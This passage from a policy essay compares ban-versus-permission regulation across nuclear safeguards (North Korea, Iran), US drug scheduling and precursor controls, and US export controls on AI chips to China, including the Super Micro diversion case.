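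The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which shifted the focus from checking whether a country's declaration was correct to checking whether it was complete. Countries that adopt it also report on uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and related research. Inspectors can visit places with no declared material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples that can reveal traces of secret nuclear work. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 countries have brought it into force.

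If the IAEA finds no sign of hidden activity in a country with the protocol, it may inspect some of that country's plants less often. This resembles the scheme Harrington proposed for pollution inspectors, in which a good record leads to lighter supervision. By the end of 2019, the IAEA (2020) had tailored plans for 131 countries, which held 97% of the nuclear material in countries with comprehensive agreements.

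### North Korea's withdrawal

In 1992, within months of starting work in North Korea, IAEA inspectors found that the country had made a false declaration. North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but chemical analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice. It suspended the decision a day before the notice ran out.

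Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. For eight years, inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. That December, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

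Safeguards gave other governments almost four years' warning of North Korea's first nuclear test, but those governments didn't use the warning to stop the programme. China and South Korea feared a war or a collapse on their borders, the United States was about to invade Iraq, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions over North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Iran from 2006 to late 2026

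Iran has been subject to both a broad ban and conditional permission with monitoring. It hid its enrichment work until an exile group exposed a plant at Natanz in 2002. From 2006, the Security Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. The ban failed. Inspectors, who could still visit declared plants, saw Iran go from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013.

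The 2015 agreement with six world powers replaced the ban with permission to enrich uranium to 3.67% and keep a small stockpile. Iran accepted much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium. The ban contributed to this result, because the sanctions that enforced it gave Iran a reason to negotiate.

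President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later and then reduced the inspectors' access.

| Period | Iran's enrichment | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to mid-2019 | Up to 3.67% | Enrichment plants every day if needed, centrifuge workshops by camera, and other sites under the Additional Protocol |
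| From February 2021 | 20%, then 60% from April | Declared plants, but no longer sites covered only by the protocol |
| From June 2022 | 60% | Declared plants, after Iran removed 27 cameras |
| June 13, 2025 | An estimated stockpile of 440.9 kg at 60% | Inspections stopped as Israel began bombing |
| Late 2026 | Unknown | Only the Bushehr power station in the latest quarter |

Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Enriching to 60% broke the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on June 12, 2025, mainly over undeclared material at older sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined.

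Iran had told the IAEA on June 12 about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. They still haven't seen it. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the agency's confidential report of November 13, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

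Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, but by November Iran had done nothing to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. European governments had meanwhile restored the UN sanctions, including the ban on enrichment, though Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was legal. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

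The estimate of 440.9 kg has not changed since June 2025 because nobody has been able to check it. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA could not establish the stockpile's size, composition or location in September. Two months later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

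### Why governments rarely admit inspectors

Some Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the way for the attacks. Israel and the United States had their own intelligence, so it isn't clear how much inspection helped them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the fear of inspections helping an attacker is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to be thorough enough to reveal cheating without exposing so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the agreement.

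In their model, a government can spend k on a secret weapons programme in each period, with a chance λ of success. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, the government keeps the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the reward for compliance, which the government loses if it is caught or its new weapon becomes known. G is what it gains by being armed. Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10%. The net temptation on the right is 4, and τ must be at least 33% to deter cheating. If λ rises to 20%, τ must be at least 88%. A civilian enrichment programme raises λ because it trains staff and builds up material, so permitting one requires much closer monitoring.

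However, the monitored government will not accept unlimited inspection. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than the government can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

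Other scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that American investigators proved it after the invasion at modest cost. But those investigators worked under a military occupation, and no government would voluntarily grant such access. Coe and Vaynman's argument about Saddam's motives is stronger, because recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime.

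Better methods can make the trade-off less severe. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators gave up on inspecting any missile site at any time and agreed instead to inspect fewer places more closely. At one factory, a sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Vaynman and Volpe explain why inspection is more acceptable for some technologies than for others. They compare 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Warships are easy to recognise, so governments could limit them and rely on spies to check. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses and its plants are mostly separate from other military secrets, so inspectors can examine an enrichment plant closely without learning much about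 a country's tanks or aircraft. Drones and cyber weapons have many uses, and it is hard to tell the military ones from the civilian ones. Governments have reached almost no agreements to limit them.

The classification involves a good deal of judgement. Vaynman and Volpe predicted that agreements on biological weapons would fail, but they count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it has no effective verification. The classification can also differ between countries. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain on a military base, where inspection revealed more than it would have at an isolated power station.

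They expect military AI to be as hard to control as drones, because inspectors would need to see inside systems that armies and companies use for many other purposes. But their study excludes components such as microprocessors, so it provides little evidence about proposals to count chips in data centres.

### What permission bought and what it cost

North Korea is the only country to have built a nuclear weapon after joining the treaty as a non-nuclear state. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Safeguards don't fully explain this, because American alliances and pressure also dissuaded several governments. Many other members never wanted a bomb, so the treaty required little change from them, which is what Downs and his co-authors mean by a shallow agreement.

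The clearest benefit of inspections was information. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration, and until June 2025 they could report the size of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile to within a fraction of a kilogram. Under a ban on all nuclear technology, they would have had no declared plants to visit, and few governments would have joined.

Allowing civilian use let countries learn most of what a weapon requires while obeying the rules. Iran enriched uranium to 60% at declared plants, with inspectors present. Japan lawfully keeps enough separated plutonium for many bombs. Good monitoring shows how close a country is to a weapon but does not undo its progress. Once the country decides to build one, other governments may have only weeks to act.

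A government can reduce this risk by allowing power reactors while banning enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates accepted such a ban in a 2009 agreement with the United States and runs its reactors on imported fuel. Many governments refuse similar terms because they would have to depend on foreign suppliers and give up what they consider a right under the treaty.

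## Drug scheduling: prohibition, prescription and control of ingredients

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 combines a broad ban with conditional permission. It sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest rules for Schedule I. Heroin is in Schedule I, so American doctors cannot prescribe it. Fentanyl, which is many times more potent than heroin, is in Schedule II, and hospitals use it every day. Drug law allows a closer comparison of the two approaches than arms treaties do, because one agency has enforced a ban and administered several kinds of permission in the same country for more than 50 years.

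### How the schedules work

Congress can schedule a drug by passing a law, or the Attorney General can do it together with the health department. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the Attorney General generally leaves this work to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

Under the Act, as published on govinfo, a drug belongs in Schedule I if it has a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. A Schedule II drug also has a high potential for abuse, and abusing it may lead to severe dependence, but it has an accepted medical use. The two schedules therefore differ more in medical use than in danger. The medical-use test is partly circular, because scientists need a special registration to study a Schedule I drug, which discourages the research that might show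 a medical use.

Schedule II drugs such as oxycodone, a strong painkiller, stay under supervision from the factory to the patient. Manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and prescribing doctors must all register with the DEA, which can suspend or revoke a registration. Each year the DEA sets a national production quota for each drug and divides it among the manufacturers. Pharmacies order their stock on a special DEA form, and both buyer and seller keep a record of the order. Manufacturers and wholesalers report their sales to a DEA database, and wholesalers must also report suspicious orders, meaning those of unusual size, frequency or pattern. Pharmacists may not refill a prescription, so patients need a new one each time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act* (2012) describes these rules as intended to allow legitimate medical, scientific and industrial use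 while preventing diversion.

### Cannabis

Cannabis has been in Schedule I since 1970. California legalised medical use in 1996, Colorado and Washington legalised recreational use by adults in 2012, and 24 states had done so by 2025. Sales allowed under these state laws were still federal crimes.

The federal government could not have enforced its cannabis ban alone, because state and local police make nearly all American drug arrests. It also largely stopped trying to enforce it. In 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors to leave state-licensed businesses alone if the states kept cannabis away from children, gangs and other states. It withdrew that guidance in 2018, but few prosecutions followed. Congress has kept the ban, but since December 2014 it has barred the department from spending money to interfere with state medical cannabis programmes.

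Police made about 870,000 cannabis arrests in 2007 and about 217,000 in 2023, more than nine in ten of them for possession. Use rose over roughly the same period. In the government's household survey, the share of people aged 12 or over who reported using cannabis in the past year was 11% in 2002, 17.5% in 2019 and 22% in 2024. A change of survey method around 2020 exaggerates the later increase, and people may be more willing to admit to using cannabis once it is legal. In a long-running school survey, however, the share of final-year students who had used cannabis in the past year fell from 36% in 2012 to 26% in 2024.

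The federal ban still had effects. Many banks refused to serve cannabis companies, the companies couldn't deduct ordinary business expenses from their federal taxes, and none could lawfully ship across a state line. But by the early 2020s the industry was selling about $30 billion worth of cannabis a year, and the federal government had no licensing scheme through which to limit potency, set testing standards or inspect farms. State regulators did that work, with mixed success. In California, unlicensed growers who paid no cannabis taxes still supplied more than half of what residents consumed in 2024.

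The Justice Department proposed moving cannabis to Schedule III in May 2024, and on December 18, 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to complete the move quickly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (2025). Schedule III is the federal category for drugs with an accepted medical use and a lower potential for abuse. An administrative law judge then held a hearing on the proposal, and in October 2026 he refused to reopen it for testimony about a critical report on the scheduling process. *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026), from NORML, which campaigns for legal cannabis, attributes the report to the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. The DEA and its opponents filed final briefs in early November, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents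 File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026), and the judge had not yet made his recommendation.

Medical cannabis businesses with state licences have been applying for federal registration, and some have sued over the conditions. The DEA is contesting the lawsuits, according to *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules* (Angell, 2026). *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* (Jackson, 2026) argues that the DEA's rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug, which cannabis is not. The industry grew up outside federal supervision, and state shops sell hundreds of varieties of the plant, none of which the Food and Drug Administration has approved as a medicine.

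### Prescription opioids

Unlike cannabis, prescription opioids were monitored. The DEA's database recorded manufacturers' and wholesalers' sales of oxycodone and hydrocodone, the two most widely abused painkillers, down to the individual pharmacy. From 2006 to 2012 it recorded sales of about 76 billion pills. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years, more than 20,000 per resident.

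Deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017, although many of the later victims had also taken illegal fentanyl. The DEA limited how much of these drugs companies could make, but it roughly quadrupled the oxycodone quota between 2002 and 2013. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the agency had responded slowly and had made poor use of its data and its strongest powers. The strongest was an order that immediately suspended a company's registration. The DEA issued 65 of these orders in fiscal year 2011 and nine in 2014, as its lawyers demanded more evidence before approving a case. After industry lobbying, Congress made the orders harder to justify in 2016.

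Wholesalers had little to fear from fines. McKesson, one of the largest, paid $13 million in 2008 for failing to report suspicious orders and $150 million in 2017 for similar failures. The 2017 payment equalled about seven hours of its revenue that year. Comparing the fine with revenue understates the burden because wholesalers' profit margins are thin, but the expected penalty was still small compared with the business at stake. States and cities later used the same sales data in court, and in 2022 the three largest wholesalers agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years.

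Conditional permission failed here because the regulator didn't act on what it knew, even though it had good records, legal powers and identifiable companies to regulate. When regulators did act, overdose deaths and prescriptions fell quickly. Around 2010 Florida had many "pill mills", clinics that sold oxycodone to almost anyone who claimed to be in pain. The state banned most doctors from dispensing such drugs themselves, and police and the DEA raided clinics. Florida's death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by 52% between 2010 and 2012. In October 2014 the DEA moved common hydrocodone pills from Schedule III to Schedule II, which ended refills. Prescriptions for them fell by 22% in a year, while prescriptions for other opioids rose by only about 5%.

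Tighter rules came too late for people who were already addicted. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, made the pill harder to crush and inject, and some users switched to heroin. Heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to more than 15,000 in 2016. A regulator that allows a large legal market to grow and then restricts it may therefore do more harm than one that restricts it from the start.

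### Methadone

Methadone is also a Schedule II opioid. It prevents withdrawal for about a day without producing much of a high in patients who take it regularly, so doctors use it to treat heroin addiction as well as pain. In the United States, any doctor with a suitable DEA registration can prescribe methadone for pain, and an ordinary pharmacy can fill the prescription, but patients being treated for addiction must usually get it from a specialised clinic that has federal certification and its own DEA registration. Before 2020, new patients had to swallow their dose in front of staff almost every day, and they could qualify for a month's take-home supply only after two years.

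Good evidence shows that methadone treatment saves lives. A 2017 review of studies covering more than 120,000 patients found 2.6 overdose deaths per 1,000 person-years during treatment and 12.7 after patients left it. Patients who stay in treatment may be more stable to begin with, so methadone probably explains only part of the difference. But randomised trials show that methadone keeps people in treatment and reduces heroin use.

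Methadone's two sets of rules allow an unusually clean comparison because the drug is the same. American deaths involving methadone rose from about 800 in 1999 to about 5,500 in 2007, and investigators traced most of the increase to methadone prescribed for pain, which doctors had begun to use as a cheap alternative to other opioids. By 2009 methadone accounted for about 2% of painkiller prescriptions and nearly a third of painkiller deaths. Some methadone also leaked from clinics, but their closely supervised supply did not drive the rise. Evidence from Britain also supports close supervision, as methadone deaths per dose prescribed fell at least fourfold between 1993 and 2008 after pharmacists began to watch patients take their doses.

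Supervision also kept patients away. About 400,000 Americans were receiving methadone from clinics in 2019, out of several million with an opioid addiction. Most counties had no clinic, and Wyoming had none. The average American lived 20 minutes' drive from the nearest clinic and less than five minutes from a pharmacy. Someone who has to travel to a clinic every morning may struggle to keep a job.

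The COVID-19 pandemic tested how much of this supervision was necessary. In March 2020 the government let clinics give stable patients 28 days' supply of methadone and less stable patients 14 days' supply. Methadone's share of overdose deaths fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 3.2% in 2021. Rising fentanyl deaths would have reduced that share anyway, but a large increase in diversion should still have shown up. The government made the looser rules permanent in 2024. The old rules had probably excluded patients for little gain in safety. Taken with the British results, this suggests that supervision matters most for new patients, and that regulators can relax it for those who have proved reliable.

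### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

Methamphetamine is in Schedule II because doctors occasionally prescribe it for attention disorders and obesity, but almost all the methamphetamine that people abuse comes from illegal laboratories. Most of those laboratories once depended on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in asthma and cold medicines. Making these chemicals takes a large industrial plant, and only nine factories in the world produced them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. The government therefore tried to control a few chemical suppliers instead of thousands of drug makers.

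*Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990's* (1996), a report by the DEA's Office of Diversion Control, describes how methamphetamine producers got around successive controls on their ingredients. In 1980 the DEA scheduled the main ingredient of the time, and producers learned to make it from other chemicals. Then they discovered ephedrine. A 1988 law required dealers in bulk ephedrine powder to keep records and report trade, but Congress exempted tablets under pressure from industry. Within a month of the law's passage, investigators found ephedrine tablets at an illegal laboratory. Mail-order firms were soon advertising bottles of 1,000 tablets in national magazines. Congress removed the exemption for simple ephedrine tablets, effective April 1994, and producers turned to pseudoephedrine, which works just as well.

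The DEA did eventually use the records to find a major supplier. Import declarations showed that huge quantities of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine were entering the country, and investigators found that the importers' main customer was Clifton Pharmaceuticals, a tablet maker in western Pennsylvania. Clifton sold mainly to three mail-order firms, which sold mostly to the West Coast. In May 1995, after an undercover purchase of 20 million tablets for $180,000, agents searched the plant and seized 25 tonnes of the two chemicals. That was enough to make about 12 to 19 tonnes of methamphetamine at the yields the DEA considered typical.

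In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured what happened to the methamphetamine market after the government disrupted the supply of ingredients in mid-1995. Their health and arrest data come from California, where use was heaviest.

| Measure | Change after the shock | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled, a rise of about $70 | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
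| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions to drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Users don't seem to have switched to cocaine or heroin, since hospital admissions for those drugs didn't change. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. A document from Santa Cruz County (1998) records that emergency cases involving methamphetamine rose in the first half of 1995 and fell in the second, when local health researchers reported shortages in San Diego, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

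The price data come from purchases by law enforcement, which are not a random sample of the market. The cause of the shock is also less certain than its size, because new regulations requiring chemical distributors to register with the DEA took effect in August 1995, three months after the raid. Other researchers studying the same period credited those regulations with a 51% fall in California arrests and a 68-point fall in purity. These figures are so close to Dobkin and Nicosia's that both sets probably describe the same event. It is unclear how much of it was due to the raid and how much to the registration rule.

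In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray review 37 attempts to control ingredients in five countries and judge 14 effective and 23 ineffective. They list the raid and the regulations as two separate successes, so their totals may count one success twice.

| Measure | Main result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| US law on bulk chemicals, in force 1989 | California methamphetamine arrests down 44%, heroin prices up 93% | Up to 3 years for methamphetamine, 2 to 5 for heroin |
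| First phase of a 1996 US law on mixed products | No effect on admissions, arrests, price or purity | |
| US state limits on cold medicines, 2004–06 | Illegal laboratories down 36%, no change in price or use | |
| US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine, 2006 | Cocaine price up 100%, past-year use down 32% | At least 7 years |
| Closure of a Mexican drug company, 2007 | US past-month methamphetamine use down 45% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

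The cocaine result is surprisingly large for a rule about one chemical, and Colombia's cocaine output was falling at about the same time. Giommoni and colleagues call for research on whether other countries that buy South American cocaine saw the same change.

Ingredient controls worked when they removed a chemical that large producers needed and could not quickly replace. They failed when they covered chemicals that producers hardly used, restricted small buyers, or left another source open. The limits on cold medicines had the last two weaknesses. Thirty-five states capped purchases, and most made customers show identification. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states before and after their laws began. The number of laboratories fell by 36%, but production fell by only about 25% because the laws mostly affected small laboratories.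 Drug tests of workers and hospital patients showed no significant change in use. Having fewer toxic home laboratories was a benefit, but Mexican producers replaced the lost supply. Giommoni and colleagues cite a later estimate that American ingredient controls more than doubled the cost of domestic production, but that imports cancelled 62 to 83% of the effect on price.

Controls can also change who supplies the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that arrests and poisonings did not fall after the Czech Republic limited ingredients, and that organised criminals became more involved in a market where most producers had been small. After Mexico banned pseudoephedrine in 2008, its large producers returned to the older ingredient that the DEA had scheduled in 1980. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time* reports that police in Pennsylvania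 seized 16 times as much methamphetamine in 2023 as in 2008, along with lower prices and higher potency in the region.

The 1995 success came from combining the two designs. The government banned unauthorised production of the drug, allowed conditional trade in its ingredients, and used the trade records to find a supplier. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the result to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients and warn that it may be difficult to repeat for drugs with more scattered sources. It is unclear how much enforcement contributed elsewhere. Giommoni and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed examined it in any depth.

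### Banning a class of chemicals

Listing drugs and ingredients one at a time encourages chemists to invent substitutes. Giommoni and colleagues describe "designer precursors", chemicals with little or no legitimate use that manufacturers create to get around a list. Drug makers did the same with fentanyl, changing the molecule slightly to produce new substances that were not on any schedule, and the DEA needed months to list each one. A 1986 law lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I substance if it is substantially similar to a listed one, but they have to prove the similarity in each case, often with chemists testifying on both sides.

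In February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed on July 16, 2025, made this permanent. The class includes any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five specified kinds of structural change, unless another schedule already lists it. Prosecutors therefore need to prove only the molecule's structure. Trafficking 100 grams or more of a mixture containing any member of the class brings a minimum of ten years in prison.

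Supporters of the ban cite the drop in police encounters with these substances after the temporary order, which the Government Accountability Office put at about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. The class ban may well have removed the incentive to invent new versions. But traffickers could sell ordinary fentanyl instead, which was already illegal without a prescription, and China's own class-wide ban in 2019 also discouraged exports. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to nearly 74,000 in 2022 before falling to about 48,000 in 2024. Some sellers also moved to nitazenes, opioids with a different structure that the definition doesn't cover.

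A ban defined by chemical structure inevitably covers substances that nobody has tested. Government scientists found that a few members of the fentanyl class had little or no opioid effect, and critics feared that the law would imprison people for selling harmless powders and block the search for new overdose treatments. Congress responded partly by making it easier for scientists to register for research on Schedule I drugs, but it did not require prosecutors to show that a substance is dangerous. A class ban therefore makes violations easier to prove, but some of those violations will be harmless.

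### New Zealand's licence for new drugs

New Zealand took the opposite approach to the same problem. By the early 2010s, corner shops were selling synthetic cannabis and party pills, and manufacturers changed the ingredients whenever the government banned one. In July 2013, Parliament voted 119 to 1 to pass the Psychoactive Substances Act, which banned the sale of any new psychoactive product unless its maker could show that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. The maker had to pay for the tests. Licensed shops could sell approved products to adults.

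The government had not yet written the detailed testing rules, so it gave interim approval to some products already on the market. Fewer than 50 of a few hundred products qualified, and the number of shops fell from 3,000 or more to about 150. By the usual measures, the market was more restricted than before, but it was also more visible. Customers queued outside the remaining shops, local newspapers reported on addicted teenagers, and residents and mayors demanded that the shops close.

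In May 2014, an election year, Parliament cancelled every interim approval. After protests over testing recreational drugs on animals, it also barred regulators from accepting animal tests as evidence that a product was safe. Companies could hardly give an untested drug to people first, so approval became almost impossible. No product has completed the process, so the Act's licensing scheme works as a ban.

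Sales continued illegally, often of stronger drugs. In 2018 the chief coroner provisionally linked synthetic cannabis to more than 40 deaths in about a year. These deaths aren't evidence that the licensed products were safe, because the government had allowed their sale before anyone had completed the new tests. New Zealand never tested the conditional permission in its law, because it postponed the safety conditions until after sales began and lost public support before they could take effect.

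### Demand, price and use

People who think drug bans fail usually argue that users will pay a great deal, so when police arrest one dealer another takes the job. American evidence supports them. The number of people behind bars for drug offences rose from about 40,000 in 1980 to more than 400,000 in the 2010s, yet between 1990 and 2007 the retail prices of heroin, cocaine and cannabis fell by 80% or more after adjusting for inflation and purity. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* likewise finds little sign that drug seizures or arrests of dealers reduce supply for long in Britain. Dobkin and colleagues are less certain. They cite one study that found enforcement had no effect on American drug prices, one that found it lowered them and one that found it raised them.

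Defenders of prohibition reply that drug prices, though falling, are still far above what they would be in a legal market. A kilogram of cocaine that costs a couple of thousand dollars in Colombia sells for $100,000 or more in small amounts in an American city, because smugglers and dealers want compensation for the risk of prison and violence. In Oregon's legal cannabis market, where sellers don't face that risk, the typical retail price of a gram fell from about $10 in late 2016 to about $4 a few years later.

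Alcohol prohibition in the United States partly supports both views. It began nationally in 1920 with few federal agents and lasted until 1933. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated from deaths, arrests and other signs that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70% as illegal suppliers became established. The weakly enforced ban still reduced drinking by about a third, but this was only about half the initial fall, and the ban also fuelled organised crime.

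The two camps are partly answering different questions. One compares a ban with legal sale, and on that comparison bans seem to raise prices and reduce use. The other compares a ban with the same ban and more police, where the gains are small unless enforcement happens to hit a bottleneck, as it did in 1995. A government with a fixed budget may therefore get most of the available price increase from modest enforcement. This is the best argument in drug policy for a broad, lightly enforced ban, but it works only when higher prices are the goal, since the highest-paying buyers still get the drug.

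Opioids are the strongest evidence that legal supply can raise use. Doctors and companies created many new users under a system of licences, quotas and records. The evidence from cannabis is weaker, because adult use began to rise before most states opened shops, and teenage use fell. Methadone shows that legal supply can also replace illegal use, but its clinics dispense it to people already addicted, and no company profits from persuading healthy people to start. Who may buy and who gains from selling more probably explain the results better than the schedule does, since oxycodone and methadone are both in Schedule II.

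## The US ban on selling advanced AI chips to China

American chip controls also ban a class of products, but they define it by performance instead of chemical structure. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, developed products that fell just outside the definition, as drug makers had done with fentanyl, though Nvidia did so lawfully. BIS then had to redraw the definition.

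### Performance limits and the chips built to fit them

From October 2022, BIS required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, servers containing them or the machines for making them, and normally refused to grant one. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips.

The first rule covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. The company kept the processor, slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same with its next chip, the much faster H100, and sold the slowed version as the H800. Slow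 links hinder training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also restricted some weaker chips based on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. These limits applied to chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and to chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell outside both limits, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

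| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Allowed |

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but could read its memory faster than an H100, which made it useful for running trained models. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, puts China's H20 purchases at almost $18 billion before the US government stopped sales in April 2025. The government reversed the decision in July, but China then restricted imports. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for chips up to the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, so the outright ban now covers only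 stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The 2023 rule also required licences for sales to several dozen other countries that might pass chips on to China, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. It left out Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, so a seller could deliver to a local company there without a licence from BIS. Prosecutors later found smugglers using all three countries. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reported in December 2026 that the Commerce Department planned to require licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

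### How a server reaches China

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert the servers unlawfully (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*).

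Brokers with customers in China told Liaw and Chang what those customers wanted. The two men then had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order the servers in its own name. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

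Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor, while false leases made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the machines. For an audit in August 2025, the group filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, and it reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Security cameras filmed Sun and a broker loosening labels and serial numbers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas.

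An officer who switched on a few servers and read the serial numbers stored in the chips would have had an advantage over one who counted boxes. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they measure a sample of cans.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang had not appeared in court by October 2026. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

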